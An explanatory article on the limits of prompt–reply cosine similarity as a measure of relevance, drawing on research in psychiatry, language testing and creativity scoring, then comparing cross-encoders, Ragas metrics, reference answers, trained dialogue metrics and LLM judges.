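A developer who wants a particular winner could choose an encoder that ranks it first. Some encoders also accept a written instruction along with the text, and the developer could choose its wording too. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried about 40 wordings of the instruction for each of 11 tasks. With its best wordings, the largest of three English BGE models rose from fifth to third in a ranking of six encoders while the others kept their usual wordings. Any of the six could come first if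 the others used their worst wordings. The study ranked encoders, not chatbots, but wording that changes an encoder's performance this much could also change which chatbot the encoder scores highest.

Repeating an analysis in several ways doesn't help if every version uses the same flawed measure. An earlier study of the two political forums found, under several statistical methods, that conservatives' comments became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu, one of whom wrote that study, then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any month and either political side. This removed all information about what conservatives or liberals were saying, yet 81% of the difference between the two groups remained. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019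 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, and this change in length had affected the cosine. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant under any of their three encoders.

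## Scoring people by how close their answers are to the question

Researchers scored people by how similar their answers were to the question long before they ranked chatbots this way. In psychiatry, low similarity may be a sign of illness, and in a language exam it may mean that the candidate has ignored the question, but in a creativity test it earns a higher mark.

### Psychiatry

Some people with schizophrenia have formal thought disorder, a disturbance of thinking that makes their speech disorganised. It includes derailment, or drifting from topic to topic. Hitczenko, Cowan and colleagues (2021), in *Automated coherence measures fail to index thought disorder in individuals at risk*, quote a speaker who begins with a geography teacher, mentions the teacher's black eyes and ends up listing other eye colours. The disorder also includes tangentiality, which in the older psychiatric literature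 means giving an off-topic answer to a question.

Clinicians usually judge these symptoms from an interview. Iter, Yoon and Jurafsky, in *Automatic Detection of Incoherent Speech for Diagnosing Schizophrenia*, point out that even trained clinicians disagree about diagnoses, and that psychiatry has no objective measure of disordered speech to compare with a blood pressure reading. Elvevåg and colleagues proposed one in 2007. They used latent semantic analysis, an early method that gives two words similar vectors if they tend to appear in the same documents. A window of fixed length moves through the answer, and at each position the software computes the cosine between the words in the window and the interviewer's question. It then fits a straight line to the results:

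$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{w}_k)\approx a+b\,k$$

Here **q** is the question's vector, **w**ₖ is the vector of the *k*th window, and the slope *b* is the person's score. If four windows have cosines of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the slope is −0.1, which means the speaker is moving away from the question. But the slope is 0 whenever the cosine stays constant, so it can't distinguish someone who is off-topic from the start and stays at 0.2 from someone who answers the question perfectly and stays at 0.6.

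Early results were encouraging. The first study to use latent semantic analysis for this purpose distinguished patients from healthy people with 80% accuracy, according to the review *Linguistic findings in persons with schizophrenia*. In 2015, Bedi and colleagues compared each sentence with the one before it instead of with the question. *The contribution of prosody to machine classification of schizophrenia* reports that this study predicted with perfect accuracy which at-risk people would develop psychosis.

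Bedi and colleagues' coherence measure was much more weakly linked to symptoms. *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths* found no significant correlation between speech and the full set of symptoms. A narrower analysis gave a correlation of 0.57, using a weighted combination of three speech measures. The weights were 0.68 for the longest phrase, 0.54 for words such as "the" and only 0.02 for coherence, so coherence contributed almost nothing unless the measures had very different scales.

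Iter and colleagues tried both methods on interviews with nine patients and five healthy people, who answered questions such as how they brush their teeth. In its original form, neither method separated the two groups. The researchers found that hesitations such as "um" lowered the scores, although healthy people hesitate too. Longer sentences raised the scores. Sentences averaged 24 words in the quarter of sentence pairs with the highest cosines, and fewer than 11 in the lowest quarter. Repetition also raised the scores, although it can be a symptom. One tangled passage about a stolen laptop kept repeating the same few words and scored 0.981.

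Iter and colleagues then removed the hesitations and tried better ways of combining word vectors. Three of ten versions of the question-based measure now separated the groups at the 5% level. This is weak evidence because there were only 14 people and so many versions to choose from. The changes also did not address repetition.

The strongest support for the idea comes from Morgan, Diederen and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis*. They asked 16 patients in a first episode of psychosis, 25 people at high risk and 13 healthy people to talk about eight pictures for a minute each. They measured how similar every sentence was to a written description of the picture, then computed the average similarity and its slope as the person talked. The groups differed in average but not in slope, so the patients mainly stayed further from the picture throughout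 rather than drifting away from it. The average also separated patients from healthy people better than any of the eleven other speech measures in the study. The published statistics imply that a random healthy person would have a higher average than a random patient nearly nine times in ten.

This is a success for a measure close to prompt–reply similarity, though a description of the picture is more informative than an ordinary question. Morgan and colleagues couldn't compute the score for free conversation because there was nothing to compare the speech with. The healthy people also had about five more years of education than the patients and did much better on a test of memory for digits. The difference in average score remained after the researchers adjusted for education, IQ or digit memory. When participants instead retold a story they had just heard, the difference was no longer significant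 after adjusting for digit memory, so that version may have measured how much of the story people remembered.

The average also did not predict who would become ill. Morgan and colleagues followed the high-risk group for about seven years, and eight of the 25 developed psychosis. Those eight people's scores did not differ significantly from the others', although a comparison of so few people could easily miss a real difference.

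### What the coherence scores measured

Hitczenko and colleagues tested whether such scores track the symptoms they are supposed to measure. They asked 36 people at high risk of psychosis and 41 healthy people to describe four memories and experiences, such as a challenge they had overcome. The researchers then compared neighbouring sentences within each answer, using 13 combinations of word vectors and ways of averaging them. Three combinations gave the healthy group significantly higher scores, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A slope measure, which compared each later sentence with the first, showed no difference between the groups.

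They examined one of the three more closely. Among the people at risk, its correlation with clinicians' ratings of disorganised communication was practically zero (−0.08). Its correlation with average sentence length across all participants was 0.66.

To see how much sentence length could explain, Hitczenko and colleagues made 1,000 versions of the speech in which they replaced every word with a random one but kept the sentences the same length. The healthy group scored higher in every version, even though both groups' words were now random. Only 3.9% of the random versions produced a larger difference between the groups than the real speech did, so what people said did contribute something.

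The arithmetic of averaging shows why gibberish can score well. Suppose that two random words have an average cosine of *m*, because all word vectors lean somewhat in a shared direction. If a text's vector is the average of its word vectors, then two texts of *k* and *n* random words have a cosine of about

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{m+\dfrac{1-m}{k}}\;\sqrt{m+\dfrac{1-m}{n}}}$$

As a text gets longer, the differences between its word vectors average out and their shared direction remains. The high-risk group averaged 29 words per sentence and the healthy group 31. If *m* is 0.2, an invented but plausible value, two 29-word sentences have a cosine of 0.879 and two 31-word sentences have a cosine of 0.886. That difference of 0.007 is close to the actual difference between the groups, about 0.01.

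### Newer encoders

Better encoders have not solved the problem. *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts* (He, Grodzki and colleagues, 2026) tested 131 measures against experts' coherence ratings of 4,800 English, 1,002 Danish and 500 Chinese texts. Only six measures gave consistent results in all three languages. Their correlations with the ratings were below 0.3 in absolute value, except for one of 0.36 in English for a measure of word predictability.

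The six included the average similarity between neighbouring sentences, but not between neighbouring words. With BERT's word vectors, more coherent texts had higher word similarity in English but lower word similarity in Chinese. In an example from He and colleagues, scrambling "A fox jumped over the tree" into "fox tree jumped over the a" raises the average word similarity from 0.465 to 0.512.

They also had experts rate the coherence of picture descriptions by 94 English speakers. The ratings evidently reflected real differences. First-episode patients were rated clearly less coherent than healthy people, and patients with lower ratings tended to have more disorganised thinking on a clinical scale. However, the experts agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how well any measure could match their ratings. The average similarity between neighbouring sentences, computed with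 a modern sentence encoder, did not significantly predict the ratings.

Some studies find higher similarity in patients, not lower. Nakamura, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *An integrative NLP framework identifies multilevel linguistic phenotypes of schizophrenia across tasks*, interviewed 104 patients and 101 healthy people in Japan. In free conversation, the patients' words were more similar to each other than the healthy people's were. An increase of one standard deviation in this similarity was associated with 2.3 times the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis. Nakamura and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing of the range of meanings patients draw on. He and colleagues cite several other studies that also found higher similarity in patients. If illness can either raise or lower similarity, neither a high nor a low score is a reliable sign of health.

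These measures may also miss mild symptoms. *A Computational Approach to Analyzing Disrupted Language in Schizophrenia* (2025) found only a small difference in BERT-based coherence between healthy people and patients whose symptoms were mostly mild to moderate, and no clear trend with severity.

These newer studies compare parts of a person's speech with each other, so they don't directly test similarity to the question. But they undermine the original measure's assumption that disordered thought increases the distance between pieces of language that belong together.

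### Language tests and essays

Examiners who use similarity want to find answers that don't address the question. A program that marks only grammar and fluency could give a high mark to a memorised speech about holidays, even if the question was about public libraries.

*Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) describes how methods for detecting off-topic answers developed. In 2010, Louis and Higgins compared essays with their exam questions. Because a question may contain only a dozen words, they first added words that were likely to appear in essays on the subject. For a question about libraries, these might include "books", "borrow" and "quiet". They also corrected the candidates' spelling so that misspelt words could be matched. Later researchers computed a grid of similarities between question and answer and trained a neural network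 to recognise the patterns that relevant answers produce. This method can work even if more similarity is not always better.

In *Gated Convolutional Bidirectional Attention-based Model for Off-topic Spoken Response Detection*, Zha, Li and Lin (2020) trained a model to pick out the topic words in a question and the key phrases in a spoken answer. They wanted it to work on questions absent from its training data, because new ones keep appearing in exams. They report significant improvements in catching off-topic answers while wrongly rejecting very few relevant ones.

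Keeping wrong rejections rare matters so much because most candidates do answer the question. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers are off-topic. A detector that catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the relevant answers will flag 90 answers correctly and 495 wrongly. Most of its flags are then wrong, even though its accuracy is about 95%. If it flags only 0.1% of the relevant answers, the number of wrong flags falls to about 10.

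Candidates can also try to fool the detector by reading the question aloud before reciting a memorised speech, since repeating any part of the question raises similarity. The 2024 essay study cites earlier work showing that most off-topic detectors could not catch answers written to deceive them. But penalising repetition would be unfair, because restating the question is an ordinary way to begin an essay, and a nervous speaker may do it to gain time.

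*Advancing Automated Speaking Assessment Leveraging Multifaceted Relevance and Grammar Information* (2025) describes a system that uses more than similarity to the question. Speech recognition transcribes the recording, and a language model splits the transcript into an answer to each question. One component assesses whether each answer is on topic. Another computes the cosine similarity between the answer and a model answer, so reading the question back would raise this score only if the model answer also repeated the question. Other components assess grammar and delivery.

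Everything in such a system depends on the transcript. If the software hears "It shuts at six" as "It's huts and sticks", the encoder will compare the question with a sentence about huts. As a rough model, suppose that recognition errors add a component to the answer's vector that is unrelated to both the question and the true answer. If this component is *e* times as long as the true vector, the score is multiplied by

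$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^2}}$$

With *e* at 0.75, the score of a relevant answer falls from 0.6 to 0.48. A cut-off of 0.5 would then reject a candidate who answered correctly. Real errors can also raise the score by chance, but garbled words will usually be less related to the question than the correct ones.

### Creativity tests

A common creativity test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a brick. Using one as a pillow for a statue is a less obvious answer than using one to build a wall. Many researchers have scored answers by semantic distance so that people don't have to judge thousands of them. This distance is usually one minus the cosine between the vectors for the object and the answer.

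*Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, which describes a free scoring platform, traces this kind of scoring to the associative theory of creativity, in which creative thinking connects ideas that are normally far apart. "Hammer" and "nail" occur in similar contexts and have a high cosine, while "hammer" and "tissue" have a low one. A good way to connect a hammer with a tissue is therefore less obvious than a good way to connect it with a nail.

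There is evidence that semantic distance captures part of what people mean by creativity. *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* describes an earlier study in which people listed uses for a brick and a bottle. Their first ideas were close in meaning to the object, and later ones were further away. In a second analysis by the same researcher, people tended to rate more distant answers as more creative.

But distance doesn't measure whether an answer is a use for the object. "Photosynthesis" is probably further from "brick" than "a pillow for a statue" is, yet it isn't a use for a brick. Someone has to remove such answers before scoring, or they would get the highest scores. Scoring replies by their similarity to the prompt has the opposite flaw, because replies that merely repeat the prompt score highly.

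Answer length also affects these scores. *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition* reports, from work by Forthmann and colleagues, that longer answers get lower distances from latent semantic analysis. The formula for averages of random words shows how this can happen without any loss of originality. With *m* at 0.2 and a one-word prompt such as "brick", the expected distance is 0.80 for a one-word answer, 0.68 for four words and 0.62 for ten. Human raters tend to find longer answers more creative, so explaining an idea in detail can raise a person's score from raters while lowering their score from the software.

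Partly for such reasons, researchers have started to move away from scoring by semantic distance. Openscoring's *Semantic Scoring*, the page for a free tool that measures distance, calls the method well validated but recommends scoring by a language model for most purposes. It reports a correlation of 0.81 between the language model's scores and human ratings. If scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, the model and human raters would agree on which of two random answers is more original about 80% of the time. Psychiatry may be moving the same way. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that language models matched experts in scoring coherence and tangentiality, although the models' results varied from run to run.

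### The same number with different meanings

Suppose an interviewer says "Tell me about a library book", and someone replies "You could press flowers in it for a wedding." A given encoder might assign the two texts a cosine similarity of 0.3. With that same score, the reply would count as original in a creativity test, but a language examiner might mark it as off-topic, and a psychiatrist might wonder whether the speaker often wanders from the question.

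| Field | What the answer is compared with | How researchers read low similarity | An answer that the score misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | A question or a description of a picture | Possible disordered thought | Tangled speech that repeats the same words |
| Language tests | The exam question | Off-topic | A memorised speech after the question read aloud |
| Creativity tests | An everyday object | Original | A random word |

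What a high cosine means depends on the purpose of the task, so researchers in each field have had to interpret the score separately and check their interpretation against human judgement. Evidence from one field doesn't automatically apply to another. For instance, a good correlation with originality ratings isn't evidence that distance measures illness, or that closeness measures the quality of a chatbot's reply.

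Ordinary conversation mixes these purposes. A friend who asks what to do with an old brick may want a sensible suggestion, a joke or just some company, and the best semantic distance between the reply and the question differs in each case.

### Unequal errors between groups of speakers

A score can be wrong more often for some groups than for others. In the study by Hitczenko and colleagues, Black speakers had lower coherence scores than White speakers and used shorter sentences, averaging 26 words rather than 32. When the researchers considered sentence length, race and a reading test together, only sentence length had a significant effect, so the racial difference in scores seems to have come from sentence length, a habit of speech unrelated to coherence. The formula for random words gives a cosine of 0.867 for two 26-word sentences and 0.889 for two 32-word ones, a larger gap than that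 between the high-risk and healthy groups. The sample was small, with only seven Black speakers in the healthy group, and the researchers call for a larger study.

Minor, Lundin and colleagues (2023) also found in *Automated measures of speech content and speech organization in schizophrenia* that several automatic speech measures varied by race, income and education. None of the measures was highly reliable when the same people took the test again. If a measure has a reliability of 0.7, for example, the typical error in one person's score is about 0.55 of the standard deviation between people. Averages for large groups can still be informative, but a single low score is weak evidence about the individual.

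Even a modest difference between group averages can greatly change the share of people who fall below a cut-off. Suppose a system flags everyone who scores more than two standard deviations below the average of the group its developers tested. If scores follow a bell curve, it flags 2.3% of that group. If another group's average is half a standard deviation lower, for reasons unrelated to what the score is supposed to measure, the system would flag 6.7% of its members, nearly three times the rate.

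Short sentences can come from illness, upbringing or personal style, so adjusting the score for sentence length could make it fairer to some healthy people but also remove part of what distinguishes patients. In the study by Morgan and colleagues, patients in a first episode of psychosis also spoke in shorter sentences than healthy people, and the difference remained after adjustment for IQ or education.

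Much less is known about people who speak a second language. Morgan and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues included only fluent speakers, and He and colleagues analysed speech only from native English speakers, so these studies can't show what score is normal for a learner. Learners often use shorter sentences and make more spelling mistakes, and an accent can cause more transcription errors. Each of these could lower their similarity scores, but the combined effect is unclear.

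The same uncertainty applies to dialects. An encoder trained mostly on standard written language may represent a dialect word poorly, and speech recognition can introduce errors before the text reaches the encoder. Hitczenko and colleagues cite evidence that speech recognition works less well for Black speakers than for White speakers. Terse speakers risk a misleading score even when they use standard language and the transcript is perfect.

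When an illness is rare, most of the people a test flags can be people who don't have it. Iter and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.7% of adults have schizophrenia. If a test correctly classified 80% of people with the illness and 80% of people without it, testing 10,000 adults would flag 56 of the 70 who were ill and 1,986 who were not. Fewer than 3% of the people flagged would have schizophrenia. The proportion would be higher in a specialist clinic, where more of the patients are ill, but Morgan and colleagues say that speech measures need further testing before even specialist clinics use them.

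A clinician who sees a low score can talk to the patient again, and an exam board can ask a second examiner to listen to the recording. Job applicants have less protection. Someone who answers "Six years" when an employer asks about their experience could score below an applicant who repeats the question and then says "two". If the employer interviews only the highest-scoring applicants, nobody is likely to discover the mistake.

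## Checks to run, and measures that do better

Prompt–reply similarity is fairly good at flagging replies that are probably off topic. If someone asks when the library closes on Fridays and the chatbot sends a soup recipe, the score will usually be low. Some good replies, such as "Six", also score low, so flagged replies should go to a person or a better measure for review rather than be deleted.

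Even this modest use needs testing on the developer's own conversations, because results from one encoder and one kind of chat often don't hold for others. The six checks below are ordered roughly from least to most work, so if the measure fails an early one, the developer can skip the rest.

### The shuffled baseline

BGE-M3's training leaves the general level of each prompt's scores loosely constrained, so a raw score means little without something to compare it with. For a shuffled baseline, take about 50 replies from other conversations, score each one against the prompt, and compute the average *m* and the standard deviation *d*. If the real reply scores *s*, its corrected score is

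$$z=\frac{s-m}{d}$$

In an invented example, the reply to one prompt scores 0.62, while shuffled replies average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the real reply 2.8 standard deviations above average. The reply to a second prompt scores 0.66, but its shuffled replies average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so it is only 1.5 standard deviations above average. The first reply has the lower raw score but shows stronger evidence of a link in topic to its prompt. If shuffled scores follow a bell curve, about one unrelated reply in 400 would score at least 2.8 standard deviations above average, and about one in 15 would score at least 1.5 above. A cut-off at 2 standard deviations would pass the first reply and flag the second.

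The correction takes almost no extra computation, because the software can reuse existing embeddings. With 50 shuffled replies, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%, so the 2.8 could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 3.1, which is precise enough for flagging.

The source of the shuffled replies affects how hard the test is. In the log of a library helpline, many conversations are about closing times, so "It shuts at six" may fit a stranger's question perfectly. Such matches raise the baseline and make the real replies stand out less. Replies from a cookery forum would make the test too easy because they are about a different subject.

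A basic test of the score is to count how often the real reply to a prompt scores higher than a reply taken at random from another conversation. Guessing would give 50%. There is no agreed minimum, but an encoder that gets below about 90% is failing at the easiest task it will get. Unless overlapping topics explain the failure, the developer should go no further with the score.

The baseline corrects for differences between prompts in the level and spread of scores, but not for replies that copy the prompt or are false. A copy of the first prompt scores 1, which is 10.4 standard deviations above the baseline. If the false reply "It shuts at nine" scores 0.006 less than the correct one (the typical gap estimated earlier for two such similar answers), its corrected score is only 0.12 lower.

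### Five more checks

The echo test uses three bad replies to each prompt: an exact copy, a rewording, and the question followed by an irrelevant sentence such as "I had soup for lunch." BGE-M3 gives the exact copy a perfect score by definition, so the test counts how many of the others pass the cut-off. If more than a few do, nobody should use the score to choose replies, train a chatbot or pay staff, because these uses reward echoing. The developer can still use it to flag past conversations if they add a separate check for repetition. A simple way is to flag high scores as well as low ones, with the upper limit set at the level where the scores for rewordings begin.

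The wrong-answer test needs a true and a false answer to each question. Arabzadeh, Bigdeli and Clarke (2024), in *Adapting Standard Retrieval Benchmarks to Evaluate Generated Answers*, produced false answers in bulk by telling language models to answer search queries incorrectly. When asked whether goldfish grow, GPT-4 wrote that they stay the same size from birth to death, while a small Llama 2 model wrote that they are cursed, immortal humans plotting revenge. GPT-4's answer makes the better test because it is false but stays on topic.

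One check is to pair each question with a true answer and a false one, and count how often the true answer is more similar to the question. With 200 questions, guessing would get between 86 and 114 right about 95% of the time. If the result falls in that range, the developer should stop presenting the score as evidence of correctness. A higher result supports using the score as evidence only for facts like those tested, so a library should test with questions about its own opening hours, not the capitals of countries.

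A length-matched comparison of speakers uses only replies to the same prompt that differ in length by, say, less than 10%. If one speaker's lead disappears or reverses, the developer should stop reporting it. When one speaker is always terse, few pairs will match. The developer can instead shuffle the replies, so that each prompt is paired with a reply the same speaker gave to a different prompt, and score them again. If a chatbot averages 0.68 and the librarians 0.60 before shuffling, and 0.50 and 0.43 after, then 0.07 of the 0.08 gap remains even though the replies no longer answer the prompts. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from length, style or some other habit.

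Repeating the measurement with a second encoder shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Assessment of Code Review Generation Approaches*, used five encoders to compare 5,164 machine-written comments on program code with comments by human experts. The rank correlation between similarity and human scores was 0.38 for the best encoder and 0.12 for the worst, which was the only one built for programming. Combining the encoders, for example by averaging their similarities, did not beat the best one. If a second encoder changes the order of the chatbots, the results don't support a ranking. Even if the order stays the same, both encoders may share a weakness, such as giving higher scores to replies that restate the question.

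The last check compares the score with human ratings, separately for each prompt. Pooling replies to different prompts can hide a correct ranking or create a false one. To avoid this, collect several on-topic replies to each prompt and subtract that prompt's average from both the scores and the ratings. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of reply *j* to prompt *i* and *h*ᵢⱼ its human rating, the correlation within prompts is

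$$r_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i)(h_{ij}-\bar{h}_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_i)^2\;\sum_{i,j}(h_{ij}-\bar{h}_i)^2}}$$

With 100 prompts, four replies to each and three raters, this takes 1,200 ratings, or about ten hours of work at 30 seconds each. The correlation between the raters, computed the same way, shows how much agreement is possible. If the score's correlation isn't clearly above zero, the developer should not use it to rank on-topic replies, even if it is good at catching off-topic ones.

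### Cross-encoders

The closest replacement for the cosine is a cross-encoder. It takes the prompt and the reply together as input, so every layer can relate words in one to words in the other before the model outputs a single score. It can therefore score "Six" as an answer to "When does the library close?" but not to "Who designed this building?" It is trained on pairs that people or software have labelled as matching or not.

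BAAI says its cross-encoders are more accurate but slower than its embedding models. It suggests using embeddings to find the best 100 documents for a query, then a cross-encoder to pick the top three. On six tests of reordering search results, mostly in Chinese, its larger cross-encoder averaged 66.1 out of 100, against 64.0 for its best Chinese embedding model. But the embedding model was ahead by about one point on two sets of medical questions.

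Speed matters less for scoring conversations than for search. Scoring a thousand prompts with one reply each takes 1,000 passes through a cross-encoder, or 2,000 shorter passes through an encoder. Speed matters more with a shuffled baseline, because 50 extra replies per prompt add 50,000 passes for the cross-encoder but none for the encoder.

A cross-encoder trained on search results has learned to recognise passages that answer queries, so it may score condolences, jokes and clarifying questions too low. It can also miss details even though it reads both texts together. One of BAAI's cross-encoders failed more than half of the negation pairs in NevIR. BAAI's cross-encoder scores have no fixed range, so developers have to use their own data to set a cut-off.

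### Questions rebuilt from the reply

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced the answer relevancy metric, which measures the cosine similarity between the real question and questions that a language model rebuilds from the reply alone. From "The library shuts at six on Fridays", a model would probably rebuild something close to the visitor's question. An encoder is better suited to comparing two questions than to comparing a question with an answer. The method can also detect when a reply leaves out part of the answer. Ragas' *Answer Relevance* gives the example of a question about where France is and what its capital is. "France is in western Europe" is a poor reply because nobody would rebuild the part about the capital from it.

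The method needs at least one call to a language model per reply and fails in predictable ways. The model might rebuild the question "What is half of twelve?" from the reply "Six" alone. It would rebuild the same question from a false "It shuts at nine" as from a reply with the correct time, so the false answer isn't marked down. Ragas also sets the score to 0 when the model labels the reply noncommittal every time, which penalises an honest "I don't know" as heavily as an evasion. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) found that some rebuilt questions were wrong or trivial paraphrases, and argues that the final cosine is still hard to interpret as an absolute value.

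Es and colleagues tested the metric on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one ordinary answer and one deliberately incomplete one, and two people judged which was more relevant. The metric picked the same answer as they did 78% of the time, with a margin of error of about 11 points. ChatGPT matched people 52% of the time when it rated each answer from 0 to 10, and 40% when it chose between them directly, worse than guessing. The ChatGPT figures come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about current judges.

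High agreement with human ratings can be misleading when people give nearly every answer the same rating. *ragR* (2026) tests a version of the Ragas metrics for the programming language R. The relevance metric's ratings matched people's exactly for 80% to 90% of answers. But in two of the three experiments, people had rated every answer fully relevant, so a program that always gave top marks would have matched them perfectly. In the third, people marked down a few answers, but the metric marked down different ones. The weighted kappa was −0.066, which is no better than chance.

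Ragas has a separate metric, called faithfulness, for unsupported statements. A language model splits the reply into short statements and checks each one against a source document, and the score is the share that the document supports. "The library shuts at six and has free parking" would get 0.5 if the document confirms only the closing time. Es and colleagues found that faithfulness matched people's choices 95% of the time. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 for the checks, faithfulness had a correlation of about 0.8 with two people's ratings of 50 answers, lower than the 0.96 correlation between the two people's ratings. The document also has to be right, because a reply can score well by repeating its errors.

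### Reference answers

Where someone can write a good answer in advance, reference similarity at least compares the reply with that answer instead of the prompt, so a reply that repeats the prompt no longer gets a perfect score. Someone has to write the references and keep them up to date. The method works best where questions recur and have one main answer, as at a library's information desk.

In the experiment with deliberate falsehoods, every model's truthful answers were closer on average to passages that people had judged relevant than its false answers were. This is encouraging, but an average doesn't show how often the true answer scored higher than the false one on the same question. Falsehoods are easier for this measure to catch when they are less similar to the relevant passages, yet Arabzadeh and colleagues call GPT-4 a more "convincing liar" than GPT-3.5 because its false answers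 were less similar. The dangerous falsehoods are those that change one detail and otherwise stay close to the reference, because the measure can still score them highly.

A good reply can also differ from the reference when a conversation allows many replies. This problem is worst for older metrics that count shared words, such as BLEU. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) gives an example with a speaker who loves going to Disney World every year. Changing the reference's opening "Yes" to "No" still gives a BLEU score of 89 out of 100, while a natural rewording of a similar reference scores 3.

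Embeddings reduce that problem but don't remove it. In the test on code comments, the best encoder's scores had a correlation of 0.38 with the human grades, compared with 0.22 for BLEU. GPT-4o reached 0.47 when asked to grade each comment against the reference, and DeepSeek-Coder reached 0.49. The human graders were also judging closeness to the reference, so the test favours methods that use a reference. Their grading took about three person-months, and about 91% of the comments got the lowest possible grade. Jiang and colleagues point out that an LLM needs a separate query for every comparison, while an encoder needs to process each text only once.

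Whether a language model rates texts one at a time or compares them in pairs can matter as much as the choice between a language model and an encoder. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2024), in *A Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Generative IR*, tested five methods on search passages that people had graded from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. Similarity to a known good passage, even with plain BERT embeddings, agreed with the human order better than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did when they rated passages one at a time. Much of the difference arose because the models often gave a good and a better passage the same rating. When they compared two passages directly, both models did better than the embeddings, especially GPT-4. They did so without seeing the known good passage that the embedding method relied on. None of the five methods checks facts, which Arabzadeh and Clarke leave to a separate step.

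### Trained dialogue metrics

Before LLM judges became common, many researchers trained smaller models to score replies. Such a model usually learns to tell a prompt's real reply from replies to other prompts, and its confidence that a new reply is real becomes the score. This method needs no reference answers or human ratings, and scoring takes little compute once the model is trained. But these models often give too high a score to replies that borrow the prompt's words.

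Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021) tested 23 metrics on ten datasets in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* and found a second weakness. The table gives the rank correlations of four trained metrics with human ratings of single replies.

| Metric | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | DailyDialog | FED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| USL-H | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
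| DEB | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| DynaEval | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

A different metric did best on each of these four datasets, even when counting tested metrics that aren't in the table. The most extreme case is HolisticEval, whose correlation was 0.76 on data its own developers had collected and −0.12 on Topical-Chat. On 40,000 replies from Twitter conversations, BERTScore, which needs a reference but no training on dialogue, reached 0.34 and beat every trained dialogue metric. A published correlation is therefore a poor guide to how a metric will do on someone else's conversations. All these correlations were also calculated across replies to different prompts, so they don't show how well each metric ranks replies to the same prompt.

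### LLM judges

An LLM judge can rate replies one at a time or pick the better of two. It can read the whole conversation, recognise an indirect answer such as "His car is still here", and check the reply against any facts the developer supplies.

In *Emphasising Structured Information*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested most of these kinds of measure on the same replies. Three people rated replies from 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and grounding. The table shows each measure's average correlation with those four ratings on conversations from DailyDialog++, the set of everyday dialogues for which annotators wrote irrelevant replies that reuse words from the conversation.

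| Measure | What it uses | With random irrelevant replies | With word-sharing irrelevant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Words shared with a reference | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore | Embeddings of the reply and a reference | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| DEB | A model trained on dialogue | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| G-Eval | GPT-4 with written criteria | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | GPT-4, a small trained model and meaning graphs | 0.57 | 0.56 |

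A meaning graph represents a text as concepts joined by labelled relations. In one example, a speaker asks whether a canyon is worth seeing, and an irrelevant reply says a movie was worth watching. Both texts contain "worth", but their graphs connect it to different concepts. Yang and colleagues train a small model on the texts and their graphs to estimate whether a reply fits. They then give the estimate and the graphs to GPT-4, which rates the reply.

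The graphs seem to explain only part of the improvement. GPT-4 already reached 0.53 on the set with random replies when its instructions included the small model's estimate but no graphs. The published p-values are inconsistent with the sample sizes. One correlation of 0.47 over 400 replies has a reported p-value of 0.24, but the correct value would be far below 0.001. The ranking of the methods is more believable than the exact figures because it is similar on two other datasets. None of these measures is the plain cosine between prompt and reply.

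Zhang and Traum compared language-model judges with people on a smaller scale. They took 20 conversations in which each speaker has a short list of personal facts, and collected the original human reply to each, plus one reply from each of two versions of a chatbot. Two people, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 rated every reply from 1 to 5. The two people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44. The four pairings of a person with a model averaged 0.43, so the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. BLEU's correlations with the two people's ratings were 0.15 and 0.02.

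Zhang and Traum describe the agreement between people and models as very high, but a correlation of 0.43 is moderate. With 20 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for a single correlation of that size is about 0 to 0.74. They also found no significant difference between the pairs of judges, but with such a small sample, this is weak evidence that the judges are interchangeable. One of the two human judges also co-wrote the study.

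A model's ratings can agree more closely with people's on a narrower task. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B rated the relevance of 100 answers from a search-based system, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average of three people's ratings. The three people agreed with each other only moderately, but averaging their ratings removes some of the noise.

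### What LLM judges get wrong

An LLM judge's preferences don't always match people's, and some are unrelated to a reply's content. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured several such biases in five models from 2024 and 2025. The models judged pairs of answers that deserved a tie, such as the same content with and without headings and lists. The bias is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the first kind.

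| Judge | Formatted text over plain | Longer text over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
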